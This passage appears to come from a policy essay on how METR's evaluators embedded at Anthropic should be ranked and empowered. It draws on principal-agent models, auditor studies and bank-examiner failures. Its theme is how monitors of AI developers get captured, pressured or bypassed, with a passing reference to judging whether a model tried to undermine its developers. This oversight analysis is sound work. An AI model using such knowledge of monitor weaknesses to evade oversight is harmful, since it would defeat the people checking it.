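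Delegation also affects how hard people investigate. Suppose the principal finds out the facts for herself half the time, and her preferred course gives the agent 40 per cent of the benefit he would get from his own. If she keeps the right to decide, his discoveries help him only when she stays uninformed, so becoming informed is worth 50 per cent of what it would be worth if she never interfered. If he has the right to decide, it is worth 80 per cent, because he gives up only a one-in-two chance of the 40 per cent he would have got by following her advice. In the model, the agent therefore investigates more when he has formal authority, and the principal investigates less.

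This argument for autonomy fits some parts of an evaluator's work better than others. Aghion and Tirole point out that it does not hold where everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct, as with embezzlement or tax evasion. In those cases, closer supervision simply makes the agent behave better. An evaluator looking for faults that nobody has thought of yet may need freedom to follow a hunch. But if the worry is that he will keep quiet about a fault he has already found, METR should watch him more closely.

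According to the model, a principal should be more willing to delegate a decision when it matters relatively little to her, when she trusts the agent to make it, and when she has little experience with such decisions herself. On the Thursday evening these considerations conflict. METR knows less than its evaluator about the training run, which favours letting him decide. But publicly accusing Anthropic of breaking a safety commitment matters a great deal to METR, and so does declaring that all is well. Demanding the logs matters much less, because a mistaken demand wastes a few people's evening.

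An intermediate arrangement lets the evaluator act first and the principal reverse the decision afterwards. If an evaluator gave a warning on Thursday night, METR's leaders could withdraw it on Friday morning, though they would look foolish. Permission to resume the run is harder to withdraw once the model has trained for several hours. A principal can seldom give up the last word completely. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) starts from the premise that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top. If that is right, how seriously the host takes an evaluator's word will depend on METR's record of backing its evaluators. A more senior job title might help a little, but probably not enough to make up for a single public reversal.

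### How much capture makes delegation a mistake?

A standard economic model quantifies the choice by combining two results. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a biased expert can credibly tell a decision-maker. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) compared listening to such an expert with letting the expert decide.

Let θ stand for how lenient a response the facts justify, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the principal should raise the alarm with everyone it can reach, and at 1 it should do nothing. The evaluator knows θ, while the principal knows only that every value is equally likely. Whoever has authority picks a response y. The principal's loss is (y − θ)², so large mistakes are much worse than small ones. The evaluator prefers a response that is more lenient than the facts justify by an amount b, so his loss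 is (y − θ − b)². The value of b measures capture, and it is zero for an evaluator who wants exactly what METR wants.

If the evaluator decides, he picks θ + b every time. The response therefore misses by b, and the principal loses b², which is 0.01 when b is 0.1 and 0.09 when b is 0.3.

If the evaluator only reports, and the principal believes whatever number he gives, he will add 0.1 to the truth. A principal who knew this would subtract 0.1, so exact numbers would soon mean nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved that the expert can credibly report only which of several intervals the truth lies in. With b at 0.1, he can distinguish at most two, with the boundary at 0.3. Below that he reports that the matter is serious, and above it he reports that it isn't. The principal responds with the middle of the reported interval, 0.15 or 0.65. When θ is 0.3, the evaluator would like a response of 0.4,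 which is equally far from both, so he gains nothing by misreporting. Each interval adds its length cubed, divided by 12, to the average loss, for a total of 0.027/12 + 0.343/12, or about 0.031. This is about three times the loss from letting him decide.

The boundary between the two intervals lies at ½ − 2b. With b at 0.3 it would fall below zero, so there is no boundary and the evaluator cannot credibly report anything. He would call every case minor, and the principal would ignore him and choose 0.5. The average loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083, slightly less than the 0.09 from delegating. Delegating is worse than ignoring him when b is above about 0.29.

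| Capture (b) | Loss if the evaluator decides | Loss if he only reports | Loss if he decides, but no more leniently than 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.054 |

Dessein found more generally that a principal should delegate unless the conflict of interest is large relative to her own uncertainty. Capture is a reason not to delegate, but it also damages reports, and in this model moderate capture damages reports faster than it damages delegated decisions. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, except when the conflict is extreme.

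The last column of the table describes a limited mandate. With b at 0.3, the evaluator may choose any response up to 0.7. When θ is below 0.4, he is too lenient by 0.3, as before. When θ is above 0.4, he stays at 0.7, the middle of the remaining range, and the average loss falls to 0.054. In practice, he could be as strict as he liked on his own judgement but could not tell the host that everything was fine. The limit helps because the principal knows which way the evaluator leans. An evaluator who hoped to make his name by exposing a scandal would need a limit on strictness instead.

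A principal that prefers to keep the decision can also improve on a plain phone call. In *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013) studied a principal who commits in advance to a restricted set of responses. The agent then reports more informatively, and the principal can do better than by delegating, although every permitted response leans somewhat towards what the agent wants. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* proves that having a junior official report to a minister through a senior one can beat delegation for some degrees of disagreement, if the senior official is biased in the opposite direction to the junior. METR's equivalent of that senior official would be a duty manager who is habitually suspicious of AI companies.

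These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, and the most important thing the model leaves out is time. If nobody at METR answers the phone and the run resumes, the response is 1 whatever the facts, and the average loss is a third. With b at 0.3, a 3 per cent chance of this is enough to make delegation the better choice again. This somewhat overstates the loss, because the model assumes that emergencies and trivial alarms are equally common, whereas most real alarms are probably minor.

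Other omissions favour keeping the decision outside. The evaluator in the model knows the truth, but a real one may not know, for example, about a backup system that recorded the whole run. Colleagues who have seen similar faults elsewhere could correct him. The principal in the model also knows the evaluator's bias, b, but capture through daily familiarity is hard to see, even for the person being captured. Finally, the model assumes that the evaluator can lie freely in his reports. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts that approach with one in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Logs make an evaluator's report more like the latter if METR can see them, and a principal who can check the evidence has less need to delegate.

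### When the power to agree is a weakness

The host does nothing in this model, but a real host bargains. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear deterrence, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that having less freedom can strengthen a negotiator. If the other side can see that the negotiator cannot concede, it must choose between his terms and no agreement. Sending an agent with fixed instructions can achieve this, as long as the other side knows about the instructions and believes the agent can't change them.

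On the Thursday evening, the head of training might propose that the run resume at eight with monitoring on half the machines, and that METR say nothing for now. The senior evaluator has the authority to accept, so the head of training has a reason to keep pressing him. He is tired, he will see these people again on Friday, and refusing looks like a personal choice. The junior evaluator can truthfully reply that a run without full monitoring is a breach under METR's written policy, and that she cannot make exceptions. An executive who wants one has to ring METR and ask people who have not spent the evening in the room.

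Her position is strong only if METR has such a policy and failing to agree has consequences. Otherwise deadlock suits the host, because the run resumes at eight whether or not she concedes anything. Schelling's argument therefore works better if METR's policy has an automatic consequence, such as a notice to its director and the host's board when a run restarts without monitoring. But fixed instructions also rule out sensible bargains. The senior evaluator might agree to a restart at ten, with monitoring on and a review of the unrecorded period, and this might be better for both organisations than anything METR wrote down in advance.

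Jean Tirole's 1986 paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* describes a different danger, that a supervisor may be bribed to hide what he finds. Tirole added to the usual model of a boss and a worker a supervisor who sometimes finds evidence about the worker that the boss cannot see. The supervisor can't forge evidence, but he can hide it and report that he found nothing. If the evidence would cost the worker money, the worker will pay up to that amount for silence. The boss must then make honesty worth more to the supervisor than the bribe, reduce what the worker stands to lose, or make it harder for the two to strike a deal.

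Suppose that a day's delay to the training run would cost the host a million dollars. By Tirole's reasoning, the evaluator's silence about the engineer's remark would be worth up to a million dollars to the host. This is as true of a junior evaluator as of a senior one, as long as METR would act on what she told it. A narrow mandate therefore does not protect against silence. But a senior evaluator who can declare on METR's behalf that the incident was harmless also gives the host protection, because it can later tell a regulator or a court that METR agreed.

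Friendliness, continued access or a hint about a future job could influence a monitor as a bribe would, though studies of people who move between regulators and industry disagree about how much such prospects matter. Friendliness alone may be enough when the facts are unclear. *Prompting the Benefit of the Doubt* (2017) describes an experiment in which people played auditors and were paid for performance. It reports that social bonds with the people preparing the accounts affected the corrections these auditors required when the evidence left some uncertainty. Monitors judging what a model did during an unmonitored night would nearly always face some uncertainty too.

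Schelling and Tirole both give reasons not to let the evaluator accept a compromise or clear the host. Their arguments give little reason to stop her from demanding the logs that night, or from warning the host that METR will treat an unmonitored restart as a breach. Even a junior evaluator could do both of these things on METR's behalf, if METR had decided beforehand what she should say.

### Do junior people ask fewer questions?

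All of this assumes that the evaluator finds something to report. The best evidence on whether an evaluator's standing affects this comes from accounting, where young auditors spend much of their time asking older managers for documents. Studies of auditors can show who finds problems and who writes them down, but not whether an evaluator should have the power to make commitments on METR's behalf, because auditors gather and report evidence without settling anything with the client on the spot.

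In 2013, the accounting researchers Bradley Bennett and Richard Hatfield published an experiment on what they called a social mismatch. They summarised it for the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) in *The Impact of the Social Mismatch between Young Staff Auditors*. The participants were graduate students who had worked full time in public accounting for at least one busy season. Each had to resolve discrepancies between a company's records and its customers' replies, and could question the company's controller (its head of accounting), played by an accounting professional. Bennett and Hatfield randomly assigned participants to a controller of similar age and experience, an older and more experienced one, or an older one who also tried to undermine their confidence.

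Of the participants who faced a controller like themselves, 83 per cent chose to meet him and ask questions. Only 35 per cent did when the controller was older and more experienced. Whether the controller was rude made no further difference. When participants could email their questions to the older controller instead, 69 per cent asked.

The participants' documentation may be more worrying. According to the abstract of the original paper, reproduced in Curious Auditor's *The Effect of the Social Mismatch between Staff Auditors and Client Management* (2014), about half of those who did not collect all the evidence documented their findings vaguely or inappropriately. This would make a reviewer less likely to notice that anything was missing. It also weakens the case for a junior evaluator backed by senior people elsewhere. A manager on the phone can only ask about what the evaluator mentions,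 and an evaluator who avoided an awkward conversation may not mention it.

This study comes closest to testing rank of the auditor studies here, but it doesn't isolate its effect. The experimenters varied the controller's age, experience and knowledge together and did not vary the auditor's grade. Giving a 24-year-old evaluator a more senior title would not change any of those things. The gap in age and experience may also be smaller at AI companies, where many engineers are young and some evaluators have more technical experience than the people they question. It is probably wider when an evaluator has to challenge the head of training. The result for email suggests an easy partial remedy, letting evaluators write to anyone on the company's messaging system.

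Interviews with working auditors are consistent with the laboratory findings. The researcher Gimbar told Insight Magazine, an accounting publication, that every staff auditor she and her colleagues interviewed could describe a negative or hostile encounter with a client. The auditors often felt inexperienced and unprepared. She added that no study has measured how many clients behave this way.

Knowledge can be as intimidating as seniority. In a study published by CPA Ontario, an accountants' professional body, former auditors who had gone to work for audited companies felt able to filter what the auditors saw, because they knew both the company's systems and how audits work. AI developers may also come to employ former evaluators, who will know which questions the embedded team is likely to ask. Deep technical experience gives an evaluator some defence against this, so a senior manager without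 it could have a harder time than a junior engineer.

### Experience and familiarity in factory audits

Companies that buy clothes, toys and electronics from factories abroad often pay auditors to check working conditions there. In 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan a few weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied which kinds of auditors report more problems. They analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Because every factory had at least two audits, they could compare different teams at the same factory.

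The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Teams reported about one more violation for every seven additional courses their best-trained member had taken. A graduate degree made no significant difference. Teams also reported more violations the longer their longest-serving member had been at the firm, though each additional year added less. Based on the rounded coefficients that Short and colleagues report, a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the firm would find roughly a fifth more violations than one whose longest-serving member had one year. The gains stop at around nine years.

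Familiarity had a weaker effect in the opposite direction. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4 per cent fewer violations. Short and colleagues allowed for factories' tendency to improve between audits, so improvement probably doesn't explain the difference. Returning auditors may focus on the problems they found last time, or come to see things as the managers do. Auditors also reported 8 per cent fewer violations when the factory or its agents paid for the audit than when the buyer did.

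These findings support sending at least one experienced, well-trained person and replacing people from time to time. They provide little evidence about rank itself, because long service usually brings promotion and the statistics can't separate the effect of an auditor's grade from that of what she has learned. Reporting more violations doesn't always make an audit better, since an experienced auditor may rightly leave out trivial ones. The researchers also did not assign auditors at random, although the firm's managers said they chose teams mainly by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader.

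Familiarity could have a much larger effect in an AI company, because an embedded evaluator sees the same people every day, while a returning factory auditor last saw them perhaps a year earlier. But repeat visits also teach an evaluator where the useful records are, and this knowledge may be worth more than in a garment factory because AI companies change their systems so often. A fall of 4 per cent is too small to justify replacing the whole team every few months.

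### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The most rigorous of these studies concerns independence. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The formal safeguards were strong. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 to do properly, which suggests some auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

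*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state regulator at 473 plants. They put about half of the plants under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

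Under the old system, auditors reported 93 per cent of plants as meeting the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant. When engineers measured the same chimneys, 59 per cent of readings were above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. The plants responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest ones made the largest reductions.

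Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 that took part in the second year. Duflo and colleagues still found the improvement when they compared each firm's reports under the old rules with its own reports under the new ones. So firms with the same qualifications told the truth more often, without anyone being promoted, when the plant no longer chose or paid them and someone might check their work. The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together, thinking that each part needed the others. With higher pay but no checks, for instance, auditors could take the money and still accept a bribe, whereas checks raise the bribe a plant must offer for a false report.

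The effect of similar reforms on AI evaluators could be much smaller than 80 per cent. METR takes no fees from the companies, so changing who pays would achieve little in its case, though needing access gives an evaluator some of the same reasons to be agreeable. Gujarat also had numerical limits and instruments that two teams could use on the same chimney a few days apart. Nobody has a comparable way to measure whether a model is trying to undermine its developers.

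Return visits look like the easiest practice to copy. METR could ask its embedded evaluators to record every anomaly they hear about, the explanation they accepted, and why they accepted it. With the host's consent, it could then send a colleague to re-examine a random fifth of the cases they had dropped.

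## What have examiners stationed inside banks achieved, and did their rank matter?

When announcing METR's placement, Anthropic compared it to that of the resident examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Bank examiners have had most of what an embedded evaluator would want, including legal powers, large teams and senior people in charge, but some of the banks they watched still had serious problems.

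The two American agencies that matter most here are the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve, the central bank, which supervises the holding companies that own them. Both supervise parts of a large group such as JPMorgan Chase.

### The team and its chief

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) assigns a separate team to each of the largest financial companies in its district. A senior supervisory officer, typically a senior vice president, leads the team and deals with the bank's chief executive and board. A deputy manages the daily work and meets executives one level down. Financial analysts talk to the chief financial officer, and other specialists talk to the heads of the bank's main businesses.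 The New York Fed therefore sends both senior and junior monitors, in a small hierarchy that roughly matches the bank's own.

In 2014 these teams had between 8 and 21 people each, averaging 12. Each team also worked with an average of nine specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or a shortage of cash. The specialists reported both to the senior supervisory officer and to the head of their own risk department, so in principle a specialist who disagreed with the team's leader had someone else to talk to.

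The OCC puts an examiner-in-charge at the head of each large bank's team. In March 2018 it had about 720 examiners for 20 banks, or 36 per bank, according to GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019). (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.)

New York Fed teams can request any report or data the bank produces and have access to its internal reporting systems. They often put the same question to several people, because inconsistent answers can be a sign of trouble. They also learn something about how the bank weighs risks by asking executives how they became comfortable with a decision. Reports arrive daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly, and there are so many that the teams mostly look for changes since the last one.

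### Where the decisions are taken

Even a senior supervisory officer can't settle a serious matter alone. If the team finds a weakness that might lead to enforcement, its own members, the risk departments and more senior managers review the finding. A committee with members from across the Federal Reserve also reviews findings about the largest companies. The legal authority belongs to the Board of Governors in Washington, which delegates the supervisory work to the regional Reserve Banks.

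At the OCC, at least two members of the team review the conclusions of an examination before the examiner-in-charge approves them and signs the letter to the bank. Deputy comptrollers, who rank above the examiner-in-charge and each oversee several banks, must approve every formal enforcement action.

The usual outcome of examiners' work is a "matter requiring attention", a written demand that the bank fix a particular problem. Regulators keep these demands confidential, but if the bank is slow to act, they can issue public orders, fine the bank, or limit its growth and dividends.

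An examiner-in-charge can therefore speak for the agency on ordinary findings once colleagues have reviewed them, but only officials outside the bank can impose the harshest measures. GAO says one reason to have so many reviewers is that a bank gains less by winning over an examiner who can't drop a finding alone. Tirole makes a similar argument about bribes.

The head of a bank's examination team could phone the chief executive at home in the evening. The chief executive would probably take the call, partly because of the examiner's rank and partly because the examiner's agency could make the bank's next year very unpleasant. METR could promote one of its six people to the same rank, but it couldn't put similar pressure on an AI company.

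| | New York Fed team, 2014 | OCC team, 2018 | METR at Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 12, plus about 9 risk specialists | About 36 on average | 6 |
| Leader | Typically a senior vice president | Examiner-in-charge | Not reported |
| Basis for access | Law | Law | Agreement with the host |
| Can the principal force a change? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the public sees | Formal enforcement actions, but not ordinary findings | Formal enforcement actions, but not ordinary findings | METR's reports, with narrow redactions |

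Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that the comparison with bank examiners works against Anthropic, because six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. He expected them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. He may be right about that, but banks are also much bigger. The banks and thrifts under the OCC employed 1.3 million people at the end of 2017, so each of the 720 large-bank examiners had at most about 1,800 employees to watch. METR's six would have the same ratio in a company of roughly 10,000 people.

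The difference in legal power between bank examiners and METR is harder to make up. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* describes supervision as combining strong powers to gather information with the discretion to act on it. At Anthropic, METR has a good deal of power to gather information but none of that discretion. Unlike bank examiners, it can tell the public what it found, so an AI company that ignores METR risks an embarrassing report rather than the sanction a bank would risk by ignoring its examiners.

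### JPMorgan's missing reports

In 2012 JPMorgan lost $6.2 billion on complex bets by traders in London, known as the "London Whale" trades. In *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that the bank had tried to hide the losses and criticised the OCC for failing to discover and properly investigate the trades, as the Los Angeles Times (2013) reported.

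The OCC's examiner-in-charge, Scott Waterhouse, told the subcommittee it was "very common" for JPMorgan to push back on examiners' findings, according to a passage reproduced by New Statesman. He remembered executives yelling at examiners and calling them "stupid". The bank stopped sending the OCC its profit and loss reports for several weeks. According to Treasury & Risk (2013), Waterhouse said Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, had ordered this because he thought the reports gave the OCC too much information. The bank also cited a data breach as a reason. When the chief financial officer agreed to resume the reports, Dimon reportedly raised his voice in anger.

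Waterhouse led the OCC's team at the bank, yet the bank still withheld data from the agency. A more senior title probably would not have helped him. A wider mandate would not have helped much either, because the OCC already had the legal power to demand the reports. A firmer superior might have made a difference. If the head of the agency had phoned Dimon the day the reports stopped and threatened formal action, they would probably have resumed sooner.

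The missing reports were only part of the problem, because JPMorgan did send the OCC reports showing that it had broken its own risk limits hundreds of times, according to Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going*. OCC officials told the Senate that they had been focusing on parts of the bank they considered riskier. One agreed that the bank's new way of measuring risk should have been a red flag. Here the examiners needed someone with the time and technical experience to understand the reports.

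### A specialist overruled at Goldman Sachs

In 2009, after the financial crisis, the New York Fed's president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision of banks. Beim and his colleagues interviewed staff and described an organisation where people were afraid to contradict their bosses, put too much weight on consensus and deferred to the banks. They recommended that the New York Fed encourage dissent and hire people who would speak up.

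Giving examiners a higher grade would not clearly fix this. It might make them bolder with bankers, but it would also give junior colleagues another senior person to fear. If a junior colleague who has seen the log file stays quiet in front of a boss who hasn't, the principal loses the more useful opinion.

The New York Fed reorganised its supervision in 2011, partly to bring its senior staff into closer contact with banks' senior managers and directors. It also began assigning risk specialists to individual banks for long periods, instead of moving them from project to project. The share of risk staff who spent at least two-thirds of their time on one company rose from under 5 per cent to more than 30 per cent.

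Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with experience in bank compliance, joined the New York Fed as a specialist in late 2011 and worked on its Goldman Sachs team. She concluded that Goldman had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Federal Reserve's guidance. The team's senior supervisory officer disagreed. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months. She sued, alleging that it had fired her for refusing to change her finding. The New York Fed denied this. A judge threw out the case in 2014 on legal grounds, without deciding who was right about Goldman. That autumn, ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published parts of conversations she had secretly recorded at work.

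Outsiders still can't say with confidence whether Segarra's finding was correct. Goldman had policies on conflicts of interest, and the dispute was over whether they met the guidance's requirements. But the case suggests that sending a senior person doesn't solve the problem, because the New York Fed's team already had one, and he overruled Segarra, the specialist. Promoting her would have changed the outcome only if she had outranked him, and then her own mistakes would have been just as hard to correct.

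It might have helped if someone outside the team had heard both sides and written down the reasons for the decision. Under a similar procedure at the OCC, an examiner who cannot resolve a disagreement with the examiner-in-charge can appeal, and the case may go to an ombudsman who reports directly to the head of the agency. Examiners have to give their names, which probably discourages some of them, although OCC guidance forbids managers from retaliating.

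METR could set up something similar with little effort. If it had a senior staff member outside the AI company who was cleared to see the embedded team's evidence, that person could also hear appeals from an evaluator who thinks the team's leader has wrongly dropped a concern.

### Problems that examiners knew about

Employees at Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened millions of accounts that customers had not authorised. The OCC published a review of its own supervision in April 2017. The reviewers found that by early 2010 examiners knew of some 700 complaints from whistleblowers about employees gaming the bank's sales incentives. The examiner-in-charge raised them with the executive who ran the branches. She replied that the bank's culture encouraged employees to make complaints and that the bank investigated them. The reviewers found no record that anyone at the OCC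 had checked whether this was true. The OCC did not fine the bank over the accounts until September 2016.

The examiner-in-charge was senior enough to get the meeting and ask the right executive the right question. He also had the power to demand the complaint files. The result might have been different if a superior had asked him the next day what he had checked, or if a second examiner had been told to reopen a sample of closed questions. An evaluator who hears on the Thursday evening that a logging server was to blame is in much the same position, and he could look at the server in perhaps an hour.

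At Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve's delay in acting was a bigger problem than what its examiners asked. The bank collapsed in March 2023, a day after depositors tried to withdraw about $42 billion. It had 31 open supervisory findings at the time, about three times as many as similar banks. In a review published that April, a team led by Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wrote that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and had not made it fix the problems they did see quickly enough. Supervisors spent months gathering evidence and building consensus, and were still preparing an enforcement agreement when the bank failed.

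A more senior lead examiner might have pushed the agreement through faster, but the review suggests that the obstacle was higher up. Staff told Barr's team that in the preceding years they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before acting. A wider mandate could have helped if it had let the lead examiner impose some restrictions without waiting for everyone to agree. It is unclear whether that would have saved the bank or only slowed its failure.

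Examiners behaved similarly before the crisis of 2007–2009. Supervisors had found underlying risks at the big banks that failed but did not always act on them, according to GAO (2019). More than a decade after the crisis began, GAO's *Bank Supervision* still described regulators' escalation procedures as incomplete. One answer is to set a deadline, so that a concern still open after, say, 30 days goes automatically to the principal's director and nobody on the embedded team needs the courage to send it.

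### Going over the examiner's head

Keeping authority outside the host does not stop the host from lobbying the people who hold it, a weakness that the economic models in the previous section leave out. When GAO interviewed 69 members of the OCC's large-bank staff, examiners in various positions said that bankers sometimes went past them to the agency's executives. Only six of the 69 added that some executives preferred to deal with the bank themselves and might not tell the examination team about the conversation. The OCC regards such contact as a normal part of understanding a bank, but its executives did not have to record these conversations, so nobody could say how often they changed a decision.

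GAO also read the working papers from three examinations. In two of them, examiners had proposed matters requiring attention that did not appear in the final letter to the bank. In one file, the team noted that the bank had begun to address the issue and that another regulator planned to look at it later in the year, but did not explain why it had dropped the demand. OCC policy required teams to delete earlier drafts, so only the ninth and final version of one examination's letter remained.

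There may have been good reasons for dropping both demands. Reviewers are supposed to remove weak findings, and bankers sometimes correct real errors. Almost half of the staff GAO interviewed said their teams held an informal meeting with the bank before the formal one at the end of an examination, and the OCC said these meetings help make sure the facts are right. Without the drafts or any minutes, though, outsiders cannot tell a sensible correction from a favour. GAO made nine recommendations, most about records and conflicts of interest. The OCC agreed with one, disagreed with five and took no position on the rest.

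METR is open to the same kind of pressure. An Anthropic executive who dislikes what an embedded evaluator is about to write can call METR's leaders, who need the company's goodwill to keep their access. A duty manager who has never met the engineers won't be swayed by friendship with them, but could still be pressured by a call from METR's own president. METR could require its leaders to write down every such conversation and show the note to the embedded team. It could also have a scribe record any changes and disagreements when evaluators debate their findings, as one regional Federal Reserve bank did at its examiners' meetings.

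### Do more examiners make banks safer?

Scandals give a lopsided picture of examiners' work, because nobody commissions a review when examiners quietly persuade a bank to fix something. Comparing large numbers of banks gives better evidence, but regulators spend the most time on the banks that worry them, so a simple comparison would make supervision look harmful.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, found a way around this. The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and the largest banks in each get extra attention. A bank might rank among the largest in one district, while a bank of the same size in another district ranks lower and gets less attention. Hirtle and her colleagues confirmed from internal timekeeping records that examiners spent more hours on the top-ranked banks, even after allowing for size, complexity and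 risk. They then matched these banks with similar ones in other districts.

The top-ranked banks had 15 to 25 per cent fewer bad loans relative to their lending, and steadier earnings. The benefit was larger in downturns, when bank failures do the most damage. The researchers estimated that a 20 per cent increase in supervisors' hours was associated with a 9 to 10 per cent fall in the volatility of earnings. They found no significant reduction in growth or profits, although some earlier research had found that tougher supervisory standards slowed lending.

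All three researchers worked at the New York Fed, which had an interest in the answer, but the *Journal of Finance* published the paper after review. The researchers list several limits, including that top-ranked banks may differ from their matches in unmeasured ways, such as how much competition they face. The data include the hours examiners worked but not how good or how senior they were. So the study is some evidence for sending more examiners or having them spend more time, but it doesn't show whether they should be more senior.

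Hirtle and colleagues suggest that attention from supervisors may help a bank's own risk managers in arguments with colleagues who want to take more risk. If so, something similar could happen at an AI company. A safety researcher who wants to keep the monitoring on could tell the head of training that METR will ask about it. This would work even if the METR evaluator were quite junior, as long as the company cared about METR's reports.

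It is less clear how much of the effect depends on the power to punish. Liberty Street Economics, a blog by New York Fed economists, describes a study in which banks became less risky after public enforcement orders against them. Every examiner in the New York Fed study was also backed by the threat of such orders. METR isn't, so the figures for banks probably overstate what its presence will achieve.

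American banks can change their supervisor by switching between a national and a state charter. Hirtle and colleagues cite research from 2011 showing that banks that switched typically received a better rating from their new supervisor. Perhaps some of them had improved, but a supervisor that can lose banks to a rival has a reason to be lenient. An evaluator that an AI company can replace with a more lenient one has the same reason.

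### Rotation, distance and comparison

Wills's longer 2025 paper on supervising AI developers collects the remedies that bank regulators and others have proposed for capture. Supervisors should move to another institution at least every five years, do more of their work away from the host's offices, and examine the same issue at several companies at once. Wills also lists overlapping agencies, outside reviews of the supervisors, a wider mix of recruits, an official devil's advocate, and a cooling-off period before a supervisor can go to work for the host.

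The New York Fed limits everyone on its bank-specific teams to five years with one company, except in special cases, but senior supervisory officers at the largest companies have stayed only 2.3 years on average. That is a short time to learn how a giant bank works, and it may leave the team's leader dependent on specialists who have been there longer. The OCC moves examiners-in-charge after five years and team leads after ten, but a team lead can satisfy the rule by taking a different post at the same bank and could in theory spend 20 years there. Deputy comptrollers, who approve formal enforcement actions, have no rotation requirement, although they had served only about three and a half years on average when GAO asked.

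Rotation will be harder for METR, which has few people with the right skills and only a handful of companies to move them between. An evaluator who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI would also bring a rival's secrets, so both companies would have to trust METR's confidentiality rules. It would be simpler to replace two of the six evaluators every few months and bring them back to METR's office. The returning evaluators could then serve as the outside colleagues who know the company well enough to ask difficult questions.

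Regulators disagree about where examiners should sit. New York Fed teams spent about 90 per cent of their hours at the banks in the decade before 2014, and about 55 per cent in 2014. The New York Fed then began to move them permanently to its own offices. It wanted examiners to share more with one another and think more independently, and remote access to the banks' systems had become much easier. The OCC planned a similar move, but its new head, Joseph Otting, cancelled it in 2017 as impractical, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*.

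Nobody seems to have compared the two policies directly. Hirtle and colleagues mention two studies from 2017 in which banks took more risk and earned less after a nearby supervisory office closed. Those studies concern examiners who moved to another town, which is a bigger change than giving up a desk inside the bank, but they suggest that distance makes supervision less effective. Distance could weaken oversight of an AI company considerably. The engineer's remark on the Thursday evening would never have reached an evaluator who worked across town, and a company may not allow its most sensitive material to leave the building. If the evaluators spent perhaps one day a week at METR's own office, they would keep most of the contact and have regular time with people who don't work with Anthropic's engineers.

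Comparing several companies may be the most useful of these remedies, because it makes excuses easier to check. If four developers can keep monitoring on through a restart and a fifth says this is technically impossible, an evaluator does not need high rank to doubt the fifth. The New York Fed's specialists who do the same job at different banks meet every week for this reason, and in 2014 its teams for the largest companies spent about a sixth of their working time on examinations and programmes that covered several companies. METR began making such comparisons with its four-company pilot in early 2026, but the information barrier around its Anthropic team makes them harder, as does OpenAI's decision to give each of its four assessors a separate task. A senior person at METR with clearance from both companies could make the comparison without passing either company's secrets to the other's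 evaluators.

Under Wills's idea of overlapping agencies, several supervisors are harder to capture than one, but each can leave a problem to the others. This may have happened at the OCC, whose own files show that its team dropped its demand after noting that another regulator planned to look. With METR at Anthropic, and METR and three other groups at OpenAI, it would be sensible to write down who is responsible for following up each concern, especially one that falls between two groups' tasks.

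## How do nuclear resident inspectors and military liaison officers divide rank and authority?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants, keeps inspectors at working plants year-round. These resident inspectors can see nearly everything at the plant but have little authority to make decisions. A military liaison officer speaks for a commander at another organization's headquarters. METR could model its embedded evaluators on either role, and the choice depends largely on how quickly an evaluator can reach someone with the power to decide.

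### The resident's job

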